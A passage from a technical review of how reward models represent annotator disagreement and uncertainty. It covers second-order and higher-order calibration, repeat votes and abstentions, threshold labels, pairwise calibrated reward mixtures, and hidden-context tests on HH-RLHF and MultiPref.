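The variance of p across pairs is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for the evenly split batch and 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 for the unanimous one. If p is 0.8 in half the pairs and 0.2 in the rest, the variance is 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09. The total variance of a vote is 0.25, and the remaining 0.16 is the average of p(1 − p). The 0.09 and 0.16 are the epistemic and aleatoric parts of the variance split described earlier, but here they come from votes instead of an ensemble's disagreement.

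Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turned this into a way of training models. Their model predicts two independent responses to the same input, and it sees the first response before predicting the second. They call this cheating, by analogy with a student who looks at a neighbour's answer. If the model already has the right probabilities, the first response is no help. If it doesn't, the first response improves the prediction of the second, and the size of the improvement measures what the model was missing:

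epistemic variance = P(first vote for A) × [P(second vote for A, given a first vote for A) − P(first vote for A)]

For the unanimous batch this is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, and for the evenly split batch it is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. A trained model can compute this for a new input without any votes on it, by assuming the first vote is for A and predicting the second.

Johnson and colleagues prove that a model with calibrated predictions of pairs is also "second-order calibrated". For each group of inputs the model cannot distinguish, both its average prediction and its estimate of how much the true probabilities vary are correct. They also show why an ensemble can miss this variation. On a simple curve-fitting problem with plenty of data, the members of their ensemble all learned the same wrong curve where the true one changed quickly, so the ensemble's estimated uncertainty there was low.

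*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to any number of labels per input. The model outputs a mixture of probabilities, such as "all at 50%" for the evenly split batch or "half at 0% and half at 100%" for the unanimous one. It is higher-order calibrated if, among the inputs that receive a given mixture, the true probabilities follow that mixture. In the entropy decomposition described earlier, the aleatoric part is then guaranteed to equal the true average unpredictability of those inputs, and the epistemic part is guaranteed to equal the average divergence of their true probabilities from the group's average.

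Checking this exactly would require the true probabilities, which nobody observes. With k labels per input, one can instead check the predicted distribution of sets of k labels. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that the error of this approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. If p(1 − p) measures aleatoric uncertainty, two labels per input are enough, which agrees with the calculation above.

MultiPref already has four votes per pair, but the usual vote-share loss makes poor use of them. This loss is linear in the vote share s, so among pairs with the same predicted preference probability p, only the average of s matters. For such pairs, a batch in which every s is 0.5 gives the same loss as a batch in which s is 1 for half the pairs and 0 for the others. This remains true when p comes from a Gaussian model. To benefit from the additional votes, a developer needs a loss that treats the votes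 on a pair jointly.

The guarantees are also only averages over groups of inputs from the same source as the multiply labelled data. They cover familiar inputs that the model fails to distinguish, which is one form of epistemic uncertainty, but they don't cover unfamiliar inputs, such as a Georgian prompt when none of the inputs from that source was in Georgian. Neither team tested a reward model. Johnson and colleagues used ambiguous images, synthetic language data and a navigation task, and Ahdritz and colleagues used image classification.

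### Asking the same person twice, or allowing no answer

Even if two votes per pair establish that people are evenly split on a comparison, it still isn't clear whether they hold different views, choose erratically or have no preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows which kinds of feedback can separate these explanations.

In their model, each annotator has a stable type, which covers values, habits and ways of reading the task. On a given comparison, an annotator of a given type chooses the first answer, chooses the second or has no strict preference, each with some probability. If the form requires a choice, an annotator with no preference flips a fair coin. A vote for the first answer counts as +1 and a vote for the second as −1. Three quantities describe a comparison:

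- The average preference, μ, is the average vote. A 70–30 split gives μ = 0.4.
- Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance between types of their average vote.
- The non-binary share, α, is the probability that an annotator has no strict preference.

Anonymous forced-choice votes determine only the mean vote, μ. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the votes are compatible with any share of annotators without a preference, α, up to 1 − |μ|, and with any level of persistent disagreement, τ, up to 1 − α − μ². For a 70–30 split, α could be as high as 60%, and τ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.84. Even an unlimited number of voters would not narrow these ranges, because each extra voter only sharpens the estimate of μ.

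Repeat votes by the same annotator determine τ, which equals the covariance between the two votes. An equivalent form is easier to use:

rate at which two different annotators disagree − rate at which one annotator disagrees with their own earlier vote = τ/2

As an example, let half the annotators usually prefer the long answer about necklaces and half the short one, with each person choosing their usual side four times in five. The average votes of the two camps are +0.6 and −0.6, so τ is 0.36. Two different people disagree half the time. One person asked twice gives different answers with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. The gap is 18 percentage points, half of 0.36. The table compares this population with three others that also split 50–50:

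| Population | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with themselves | τ | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two camps, fully consistent | 50% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Two camps, each person consistent four times in five | 50% | 32% | 0.36 | 0 |
| Everyone has a view but chooses erratically | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 |

Repeat votes do not separate the last two rows, but an option to abstain does, because it reveals α directly. Abstentions alone do not separate the first three rows, so both kinds of feedback are necessary. Saravanan and colleagues suggest a different action for each case: personalising the chatbot where τ is high, asking for more information or abstaining where α is high, and averaging away the noise where both are low.

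Developers sometimes collect information about ties and then discard it. MultiPref lets annotators record a tie, but *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* counts each tie as half a vote for each response. Two votes for A and two ties then give A a vote share of 0.75, the same as three votes for A and one for B.

These results concern individual comparisons, and measuring τ for even one takes many votes. Saravanan and colleagues tested their rule only on synthetic data, with 512 anonymous votes per comparison and up to 64 repeat pairs and 64 votes with an abstain option. But under their worst-case bound, with the thresholds from that test, choosing the right action for one comparison with 95% confidence would take about 9,000 repeat pairs and 36,000 anonymous votes. Averaging over many comparisons would be more practical. The disagreement formula is linear, so the average gap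 across a dataset gives the average persistent disagreement, even with only a few votes on each pair.

The covariance result also assumes that an annotator's repeat vote is independent of the earlier one, given their type. τ will be too high if people remember their previous choice and stick to it, or if they have no preference but always break ties in favour of, say, the longer answer. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that a high τ does not prove a difference in values, because stable differences in how people read the question, like those that Ghafouri and colleagues describe, also raise τ.

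### Knowing who voted

Anonymous votes also hide differences in reliability between annotators. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, include information about the annotator, such as age or other demographic details, and let it scale the lead in reward:

P(annotator with context x prefers A to B) = σ(s(x) · (r(A) − r(B)))

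All annotators share the reward r, and s(x) describes how closely an annotator follows it. When A's reward is 1 higher than B's, an annotator with s(x) = 2 chooses A 88% of the time, and one with s(x) = 0.5 does so 62% of the time. The scaling problem also arises here, because doubling s and halving r leaves these probabilities unchanged. Liu and colleagues remove this ambiguity by assuming that one part of s(x) is known and not zero.

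The method produces confidence intervals for the rewards. Unlike the spread of a Gaussian reward model, these intervals measure how far the estimated reward may be from its true value because the sample of votes is limited, so they get narrower as votes accumulate, however much people disagree. Liu and colleagues use the lower end of the interval to choose among candidate answers. This is a reasonable use of epistemic uncertainty, but the intervals depend on the assumption that the reward is a linear function of known features, so they would not reveal that those features are inadequate for a new kind of prompt.

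The model also assigns each answer the same reward for every annotator. An annotator with a negative scale tends to choose the answer with the lower reward, which Liu and colleagues describe as non-expert or even adversarial behaviour. In the college admissions example, a low-income student who wants information about the Pell Grant could look like an unreliable judge of what the majority wants. The method is better suited to tasks with a correct answer, where annotators differ mainly in expertise.

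### Two quality thresholds for each answer

The additional votes do not determine the shift and scale of a Gaussian reward model, because they all compare answers to the same prompt. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proposes labeling individual answers instead. Each answer gets two yes-or-no labels, which record whether its quality reaches a lower threshold t₁ and a higher threshold t₂. Together, the labels sort answers into bad, normal and good.

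If an answer's quality has mean m and standard deviation d, the chance that it reaches threshold t₁ is q₁ = Φ((m − t₁)/d), and similarly for t₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which Φ equals q₁ and q₂. The two equations then have a unique solution:

d = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and m = t₁ + d · z₁

With thresholds of −1 and 1, an answer that reaches the lower one 84% of the time and the higher one 50% of the time has z₁ of about 1 and z₂ of 0, so its spread is d = 2 and its mean is m = 1. If it reaches the lower one 98% of the time instead, z₁ is about 2, which gives d = 1 with the same mean. Using the same thresholds for every prompt fixes the shift and scale across all prompts.

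Training minimises a sum of two losses:

total loss = vote-share loss + λ × threshold loss

The vote-share loss uses the Gaussian model's prediction for p. The threshold loss is −log of the predicted probability of the answer's category, where the three categories have probabilities 1 − q₁, q₁ − q₂ and q₂. The weight λ was 0.1 in the experiments on real data. The paper proves that, under smoothness assumptions, the estimated mean and standard deviation converge to the true functions at a rate that depends on the smaller of the two datasets, so extra votes cannot make up for a lack of threshold labels. Thresholds that are very close together or very extreme carry little information.

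In a simulation with known means and standard deviations, the two-threshold model recovered both more accurately than a Gaussian model trained only on votes. It remained clearly more accurate even when 40% of the threshold labels were wrong.

The public preference datasets lack such labels, so the researchers generated them. One set came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B, an existing reward model. Two others came from the language models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which rated each answer on six qualities such as factual correctness and clarity. The thresholds were the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. The following figures are accuracies on RewardBench for reward models built on Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest of three sizes:

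| Training data | Bradley–Terry, vote shares | Bradley–Terry, majority labels | Gaussian | Thresholds, Skywork | Thresholds, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Thresholds, DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 44.7% | 58.6% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 55.6% | 58.6% |
| HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 73.5% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 73.5% | 72.7% |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 64.8% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 71.5% |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 68.6% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 70.3% |

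The ordinary Gaussian model did worse than the better of the two Bradley–Terry models on every dataset, so adding a standard deviation did not help by itself. Thresholds from Skywork gave the highest accuracy on all four datasets, although the lead on PersonalLLM was small and shared. With an 8-billion-parameter model, thresholds still helped on MultiPref, where accuracy was between 80.7% and 83.1% with them and 78.3% for the Gaussian model. They made little difference on HelpSteer2, where accuracy was between 87.6% and 88.8% with them and 88.2% for the Gaussian model. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the 8-billion-parameter models with thresholds were never more than 1.4 points ahead of the Gaussian model.

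The gains may not come from a better estimate of the variance. Skywork's model alone scores 93.1% on RewardBench, so its labels contain a lot of information about which answers are good. The comparison does not include a Bradley–Terry model trained with the same quality labels, which would show how much of the gain comes from that information. The gains can't come entirely from copying the judge, because the 8-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref with labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 83.1%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash itself scored 81.7%.

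The learned standard deviation is harder to interpret. The proof treats a threshold label as a fresh draw from the answer's distribution of quality, so a contested answer sometimes reaches the threshold and sometimes doesn't. The simulation generated its labels this way, but in the experiments on real data, the label is a fixed function of one score from one judge. A divisive answer that Skywork's model scores highly gets the label "good" every time. If the reward model could predict these labels perfectly, the threshold loss would push its standard deviations toward zero, even for answers that people disagreed about. As with the unanimous batch, any width that comes from this loss reflects how hard it is to predict the judge's category from the text, rather than disagreement about the answer.

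The vote-share loss pulls the standard deviation toward human disagreement, but imperfectly. The researchers discarded pairs with a vote share of exactly 0.5, which are the most contested, and the "votes" in PersonalLLM come from ten reward models, not people. Skywork's scores may also reintroduce part of the original problem. If Skywork's model was trained on comparisons, as most reward models are, its offsets between prompts are arbitrary, and taking percentiles across all prompts treats those offsets as differences in quality.

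The paper's evidence that thresholds separate quality from uncertainty is that the learned means and standard deviations became less correlated. This shows that the thresholds changed the solution, but not that the new standard deviations are correct, because quality and disagreement could well be related in reality. A direct test would check whether people disagree more about answers with wider distributions.

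If several people labeled each answer, the standard deviation would have a clearer meaning, because q₁ and q₂ would be the shares of people who think the answer reaches each threshold. But people also use rating scales differently. In the earlier example, the lenient and strict annotators' ratings of each answer differ by five points, although they all prefer the same answer. The model would need a wide distribution to fit their threshold labels and a narrow one to fit their votes, but it has only one standard deviation per answer.

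## Mixtures of reward functions that match the share of annotators

A mixture of reward functions can fit both the lenient and the strict annotators, unlike a Gaussian reward model, because it keeps each annotator's scores for the two answers together. One function can rate the answers 8 and 7 while another rates them 3 and 2. Both rank the first answer higher, so the mixture predicts a unanimous vote. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025) learn such mixtures from vote shares alone, without knowing who cast which vote, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*.

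They call a mixture an ensemble, and *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* lists their method alongside ordinary ensembles. But the members of a mixture represent different preferences and should disagree wherever people do, whereas disagreement within an ordinary ensemble is a sign of ignorance.

### Pairwise calibration

A mixture has k reward functions, r₁ to rₖ, with weights α₁ to αₖ that add up to 1. Its predicted share for answer A over answer B is the total weight of the functions that score A higher:

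predicted share = sum over j of αⱼ × (1 if rⱼ(x, A) > rⱼ(x, B), otherwise 0)

The mixture is perfectly pairwise calibrated if this predicted share equals the share of all annotators who prefer A, for every prompt and pair of answers. Its error is the average of (predicted share − true share)², taken over prompts from the training distribution and pairs of answers from the model before fine-tuning. A mixture with an average error of at most ε is ε-pairwise calibrated. For example, three equally weighted functions can only predict 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If 60% of annotators prefer A, the closest prediction is 2/3, which gives a squared error of 0.0044.

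Pairwise calibration is stricter than calibration in the usual sense, where a forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. Predicting 0.5 for every pair would pass the usual test if the two answers in each pair came in random order, but pairwise calibration requires the prediction to match the share of annotators on each pair.

Votes can also form patterns that no single score reproduces. Suppose a third of annotators hold each of these rankings:

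| Ranking | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | yes | yes | no |
| B, C, A | no | yes | yes |
| C, A, B | yes | no | yes |

If two-thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, no single score per answer can match all three majorities. A Bradley–Terry model trained on these shares does best by scoring the answers equally, so it predicts 0.5 for each pair and is off by 1/6. A Gaussian reward model cannot reproduce the cycle either, because it always predicts a majority for the answer with the higher mean. The categorical model draws the two scores independently and can produce cycles, but by a classical result on "intransitive dice", the three majorities cannot all exceed about 62%. An equal mixture of the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B matches the votes exactly.

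Mixtures also cannot match every set of shares. Each ranking agrees with at most two of the three statements in the table's header, so the three shares cannot add up to more than 2. In a cycle of 70% majorities they would add up to 2.1, which is impossible if every annotator has a consistent ranking.

### What the theorems guarantee

If annotators are consistent, a perfectly calibrated mixture always exists, because each annotator can be given their own reward function, with all functions weighted equally. For one prompt with m answers, Carathéodory's theorem, a standard result on weighted averages, guarantees an exact mixture of at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 functions, one more than the number of answer pairs. For eight answers, that is at most 29 functions, however many annotators there are.

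Halpern and colleagues prove that finding such a mixture is NP-hard, even for one prompt with all the true shares known, so no algorithm can do it in a reasonable time on every large instance unless P = NP. In the proof, each ranking is a list of zeros and ones, with one entry per pair, and the vote shares that a population can produce are the weighted averages of these lists. A fast way to find mixtures would therefore also be a fast way to tell whether a given table of shares is possible. By a known result in optimisation, such a test would give a fast way to minimise any weighted sum of the shares. One of those minimisations solves the minimum feedback arc set problem, the NP-hard problem of ordering a set of items so that the fewest "this before that" requirements are broken. The result concerns exact matches in the worst case, so it is not a great obstacle to a developer who would accept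 a small error.

The number of functions needed to reach a small error depends only on ε. If we draw k annotators at random and give their reward functions equal weight, the mixture's prediction for a pair is the result of a poll of those k people. When the true share is p, the expected squared error is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). At least one draw must do as well as the average, so 25 functions are enough for a mean squared error of 0.01, however many annotators, prompts and answers there are. With eight functions the bound is 0.031, which is a root-mean-square error of at most about 18 percentage points. The proof shows that a good small mixture exists, but not how to train one, because it uses the annotators' own reward functions, which nobody has.

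A calibrated mixture could still contain a function that most people would find repellent. Halpern and colleagues give each function a disagreement score, the chance that it orders a random pair differently from a random annotator. They call a function an outlier if its score is above β times the lowest achievable score, plus (β + 1)√ε. Outliers hold at most 1/(β − 1) of the weight, and removing them leaves an error of at most (√ε + 1/(β − 1))². The proof uses the fact that a function's distance from the mixture's predicted shares equals its average distance from the mixture's members. If a function is close to those predictions, members far from it can therefore hold little weight. Removing outliers requires no new votes, because one can measure these distances from the mixture's own predictions.

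The bound is loose where people disagree a lot. In MultiPref, the more popular answer gets 63% of votes on average by the paper's count, so even the best function fails to match 37% of votes. No score can exceed 100%, so outliers can exist only if β is below 2.7. At that value, the theorem's upper limit on their total weight is 59%.

Pruning outliers can also remove a minority's reward function. On comparisons like the Pell Grant one, where customers vote 80 to 20 against the information, the low-income students' function disagrees with 80% of annotators, while the lowest achievable score is 20%. With perfect calibration and β = 3, the cutoff is 60%, so pruning removes their function. This adds only 0.04 to the squared error, well within the bound. Over a broad range of prompts, the students would probably agree with everyone else often enough to keep their function below the cutoff, but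 the score doesn't show whether a function represents an extreme view or a minority's need.

According to the last theorem, the error on a sample of comparisons approaches the error on the whole distribution as the sample grows. The amount of data required grows slightly faster than k times d, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of comparisons that the reward functions can decide in every possible combination. Smaller mixtures therefore need less data, but the paper's datasets are still far too small for the bound to be informative. If each function is a linear layer on the 4,096 numbers that Llama-3-8B computes for a text, d can be 4,096, and a mixture of eight would need nearly 40 million comparisons before the bound fell below 1, the largest possible squared error. The biggest dataset in the paper has 263,256 comparisons, and the researchers fine-tuned the whole network, which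 can only raise d.

### The error that few votes leave behind

The true share on a pair is unknown. Developers have only the share among the n annotators who voted, and measuring the error against that adds a constant:

expected measured error = true error + average of p(1 − p)/n

With four votes on an evenly split pair, the extra term is 0.25/4 = 0.0625. A perfect mixture would predict 0.5 and still appear to be off by that much, since four voters often split three to one or vote unanimously. Ten votes would reduce the term to 0.025. The term is the same for every mixture, so it does not change which of two mixtures is better. But a mixture with a measured error of 0.07 on four-vote data like this could be close to perfect.

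One can estimate this term and subtract it. If s is the observed share of n votes, the estimate s(1 − s)/(n − 1) equals the term on average. With four votes, the estimate is 0.083 for a two–two split, 0.0625 for three–one and 0 for a unanimous vote. Weighted by how often each result occurs, these average 0.0625 on pairs that divide the annotator population evenly.

### Training one function at a time

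Fitting all the functions and weights together would be too expensive, so Halpern and colleagues add one function at a time, a technique called forward stagewise additive modelling:

1. Fine-tune a language model as a reward model on the vote shares, minimising the squared difference between the share and σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)).
2. On each training pair, subtract the mixture's predicted share from the observed one. The result is the remaining error.
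3. Start again from the original language model and train a new reward model so that its σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)) comes as close as possible to the remaining error.
4. Add the new model to the mixture, then choose all the weights afresh to minimise the squared error on the training data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds, or until the error on held-out data stops falling.

The sigmoid only serves for training. In the mixture, each model casts its whole weight for the answer it scores higher.

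Suppose three out of four annotators prefer A and the first model also scores A higher. The mixture predicts 1, which leaves an error of −0.25, so the second model minimizes its loss by scoring B higher. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the mixture then matches the annotators' vote.

However, what the new model learns depends on the order in which the data lists the two answers. If the order is reversed, the observed share is 0.25, the prediction is 0 and the remaining error is +0.25. A sigmoid near 0.25 again favours the answer listed second, which is now A, the popular one, so the model learns to agree with the majority rather than dissent. If the order is random, the two cases average to a sensible target of 0.5 plus the remaining error (here 0.25 for the popular answer). If the data always lists the popular answer first, the new model learns to oppose the majority nearly everywhere.

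### Results on four datasets

The researchers trained mixtures of up to eight functions on four datasets, starting from fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B:

| Dataset | Comparisons | Source of votes | Votes per comparison | Average majority share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | people | 4 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | ten reward models | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | people | 3.5 | 74% |
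| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | people | 7.56 | 84% |

HelpSteer2 has about 11,000 prompts with two answers each, so the 21,000 figure is probably the number of answers. Its votes come from comparing the helpfulness ratings that annotators gave each answer. MultiPref's 63% is suspiciously low, since four people flipping coins would produce an average majority of 69%. Perhaps ties stayed in the count, although the paper describes excluding them.

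The baseline is an ideal single reward function that always picks the answer most annotators chose. Its squared error on a pair of answers is the square of the minority's share, so a 3–1 vote gives 0.0625 and a 2–2 vote gives 0.25. On held-out prompts from all four datasets, mixtures of two to four reward functions had a lower error than this baseline, and the gains levelled off at around six functions.

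In one respect the baseline is generous. It uses the recorded votes on the held-out pairs, so it knows which side won even when the result was luck. On evenly split pairs with four votes, it averages an error of 0.125, while a real function that had to choose a side in advance would average 0.3125. And in a dataset with cycles, no single function could pick every majority winner. (HelpSteer2 cannot contain cycles because it has only two answers per prompt. PersonalLLM can, since it has 28 comparisons per prompt, the number of pairs among eight answers.)

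To check that the functions differed, the researchers took 50 prompts from outside the training data, sampled 100 answers to each and had every function rank them. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones. They found that the functions were distinct, with the highest correlations on Reddit TL;DR. They interpret lower correlations as greater diversity, but lower correlations could also mean that the functions ranked unfamiliar answers partly at random.

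Some hand-picked examples show which answers the different functions ranked first. For a question about whether the Bible is based on facts, five functions ranked five different answers first, all of them cautious and differing mainly in length and emphasis. For a question about which sport is hardest, the first and fifth functions ranked the same answer first. These are mild differences of style, and it is hard to see a distinct group of annotators behind any of them.

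### A fairer baseline

A function that must choose a side cannot express a split vote, so beating it on contested data is easy. Consider a "model" that predicts 0.5 for every pair. If a share q of the annotators chose the more popular answer, its squared error is (q − 0.5)², compared with (1 − q)² for the ideal single function. The difference simplifies to

(1 − q)² − (q − 0.5)² = 0.75 − q

So only the average of q matters, and the constant prediction beats the ideal function whenever the average majority share is below 75%. By the figures in the table, it beats the ideal function by 0.12 on MultiPref and 0.01 on HelpSteer2, and loses by 0.01 on PersonalLLM and 0.09 on Reddit TL;DR. A mixture can make this constant prediction without learning anything, by giving equal weights to any reward function and its exact reverse. Beating the ideal function on MultiPref or HelpSteer2 is therefore weak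 evidence that a mixture has learned anything. The results on PersonalLLM and Reddit TL;DR are better evidence, because a mixture that beats the ideal function there also beats the constant prediction.

The natural alternative to a mixture is a single Bradley–Terry model trained on vote shares. It outputs a probability, so it avoids the limit on functions that choose a side, and with two answers per prompt it can match any share strictly between 0 and 1. Other single models can also match vote shares. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains a language model to predict the share of people who would prefer an answer, and proves that a reward based on squared error is highest when the predicted share is correct, provided the model is flexible enough to output it.

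Step 1 of Halpern and colleagues' procedure already trains a single probabilistic model of this kind, but they use only its choice of winner and discard the probability. Comparing that probability with the full mixture on the same held-out pairs would have taken almost no extra work. The mixture might have done better, since the Bradley–Terry models of Zhang and colleagues failed to recognise contested pairs even after training on all the votes. But the experiments don't show that a mixture predicts vote shares better than one well-trained probabilistic model.

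*MiCRo* (2025), which also learns mixtures, proves that a single Bradley–Terry model has an irreducible error when subgroups of the population have different preferences, and that the error grows as those preferences diverge. This result matters if the model can identify a user's subgroup. With two answers per prompt and anonymous votes, a single model that matches the vote share still has some loss because the next vote is unpredictable, and a mixture has the same loss.

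The better argument for mixtures is that a developer can train a separate chatbot on each reward function, as Halpern and colleagues propose. The developer could then show users answers from all the chatbots, merge the answers into one, pick the chatbot that suits a user's stated preference, or choose one at random for each request in proportion to the mixture weights. A single model that predicts 0.5 doesn't provide such a set of viewpoints. But these uses depend on which functions are in the mixture, and the votes don't determine that.

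### Different mixtures, same votes

If all six possible rankings of answers A, B and C are equally common in a population, B is the favourite of one person in three. B is nobody's favourite if half the people rank the answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations. A mixture of reward functions could represent either population with perfect pairwise calibration, but if a developer trains a chatbot on each function and each chatbot gives its top answer, users will see B a third of the time with one mixture and never with the other. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons of two answers cannot determine people's favourites among larger sets, and suggest asking annotators for rankings or for the best of several answers.

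The shares can also shift during training. Developers usually penalise a chatbot for moving far from the original model, so it will not always give the answer with the higher score. With a penalty strength of 1, equal starting probabilities and a score difference of 1, it chooses the higher-scoring of two answers 73% of the time. If 70% of the weight favours A, the chatbots together choose A 0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.27 = 59% of the time. Weaker penalties or larger score gaps bring this closer to 70%, but pairwise calibration does not constrain the size of the gaps.

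Noise can also lead a calibrated mixture to include preferences that nobody holds. Suppose everyone has the same taste but chooses carelessly one time in five, so every vote splits 80–20. One calibrated mixture gives 80% of the weight to a function that orders every pair correctly and 20% to one that orders every pair backwards. A chatbot trained on the second function would learn to give bad answers. With two answers per prompt, five equally weighted functions that each get a different fifth of the pairs wrong would fit the votes just as well. Saravanan and colleagues show that anonymous votes cannot establish whether a split is lasting, but a mixture can only represent a split as lasting.

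Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many mixtures can produce the same votes, and they aim for any calibrated mixture instead of the true groups. They defend this partly by arguing that people's preferences vary with context, so fixed groups may not exist. This defence is reasonable when the goal is to reproduce vote shares, but weaker when the goal is to match a chatbot to a particular user, because a reward function that agrees with the user on one topic may reflect a stranger's preferences on another.

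Stronger assumptions can narrow the set of mixtures that match the votes. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) studies when pairwise comparisons determine a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. With two such models and n answers to a prompt, there are 2n − 1 unknowns and n(n − 1)/2 vote shares, so determining the mixture requires at least five answers. Even then, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) lists efficient algorithms with guaranteed convergence for these mixtures as an open problem. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without such assumptions, no method can learn even how answers rank by average reward when there are two or more types of user, unless it has information about the annotators.

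Information about annotators also has limits. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) ties each member of an ensemble to a specific annotator in subjective labelling tasks. This helped on two datasets where each annotator had labelled enough items to show a stable outlook. It worked less well on a dataset with 670 annotators and patchy coverage, and on one with only three annotators.

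*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) starts from known user groups, which may overlap, and learns one policy that depends on a user's memberships. For each group, it measures the ratio of the average utility under the group's best fixed policy to the utility the group gets. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the ratio for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for a method that ignored groups. Using known groups avoids guessing who the members of a mixture are, but somebody has to choose the groups beforehand.

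PersonalLLM is unusual in that its voters are ten known reward models, so a learned mixture can be checked against them. Giving each model a weight of one-tenth reproduces the votes exactly. Comparing the models' rankings with those of the learned functions would show whether the procedure finds the real voters or a different set with the same vote totals.

### Prompts the average does not cover

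Pairwise calibration is averaged over the training distribution, so a low error can hide large errors on some pairs even within that distribution. An error of 0.01 could mean that every predicted share is off by 10 percentage points, or that the mixture is exact on 96% of pairs and off by 50 points on the rest, which might be all the prompts in a rare language.

Outside that distribution, the predicted share is not guaranteed to match the share of annotators. Eight functions with equal weights will still rank two answers to the Georgian prompt. If five of them happen to favour the first answer, the predicted share is 62.5%, the same as for a familiar pair that divides people in that proportion. If all eight functions share a bias from the language model they started from, they may agree on the wrong answer, and the mixture will then predict a unanimous vote.

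The problem also arises on familiar prompts once a developer trains chatbots on the reward functions. Calibration covers pairs of answers from the original model, and training moves the chatbots' answers away from that model's answers.

A developer could train an ensemble of mixtures on different samples of the data and treat differences between their predicted shares as a sign that a prompt is unfamiliar. As with any ensemble, this works only if their predictions differ on unfamiliar prompts.

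## Tests on data where the disagreement is known

The theory leaves open whether the spread a trained model predicts reflects how people disagree. Researchers can test this on data where they know the disagreement, either because they planted it or because several annotators judged each item. When they plant the disagreement, they also know its cause. Repeated votes are closer to real use, but a handful of annotators gives only a rough estimate of how a larger population would split.

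### Two objectives in one dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues created a known disagreement using HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. Annotators picked the more helpful of two answers in one part of the dataset and the more harmless one in the other. If a user asks how to break into a house, annotators may pick detailed instructions under the first criterion but reject them under the second. The input to a reward model trained on both parts does not include the criterion behind each label, so the criterion is hidden context.

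The original labels did not work for this because the reward models learned to infer from the prompt which criterion to apply. Most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to elicit harmful behaviour, while most in the helpfulness part were innocent requests. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion.

They summarise how much hidden context a model has found with a version of r², a statistic from regression:

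r² = variance of the means across answers / (variance of the means across answers + average variance of an answer's distribution)

It runs from 0 to 1, and they read 1 − r² as the proportion of variance that comes from hidden context. It should therefore fall when the two sets of labels are mixed:

| Training labels | Mean-and-variance model | Categorical model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
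| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

It did fall for both models. The planted disagreement was also large. A standard reward model trained only on harmlessness labels picked the more helpful answer 49.5% of the time, so the two criteria probably conflict on about half of the pairs.

A single r² value means little, because 0.53 appears in the table both for mixed labels and for a single criterion. The categorical model's values are lower throughout, perhaps partly because its training includes a bonus for spread-out distributions.

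The statistic also counts differences between prompts, which votes do not determine. Suppose the means have a variance of 1 and the distributions have an average variance of 1, so that r² is 0.5. Adding a random constant with a variance of 3 to both means on each prompt raises r² to 0.8 without changing any predicted vote. Networks that share a design and a training procedure probably have similar offsets, so comparisons within a column are more trustworthy than any one entry.

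Careless labelling would also lower r², and these labels are noisy. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human label only 63% of the time when both used the same criterion. The single-criterion datasets appear to contain the same blend of human and machine labels, so the noise should affect every row, and the drop probably comes from mixing the two criteria. But a developer who measured an r² of 0.53 on a new dataset could not tell whether the annotators had used two criteria or had just been careless.

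The r² comparison covers whole datasets, but a developer wants to know which answers are contested. The researchers had a language model that could label any pair by both criteria, so they could have checked whether the answers on which the criteria conflict got the wide distributions. They show this for only one example, a request for an article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign, where the harmful answer got the larger variance.

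### What annotators disagree about

Datasets with several votes per pair allow that check on every pair. Zhang and colleagues used about 10,000 pairs from MultiPref and 12,000 from HelpSteer2, restoring the high-disagreement samples that HelpSteer2's public release had left out. They count a pair as contested if annotators preferred different answers, unless all the preferences were slight. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators called opposite answers significantly better.

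When the researchers sorted contested pairs by apparent cause, they found ten causes, with these frequencies:

| Cause | What people disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | which reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
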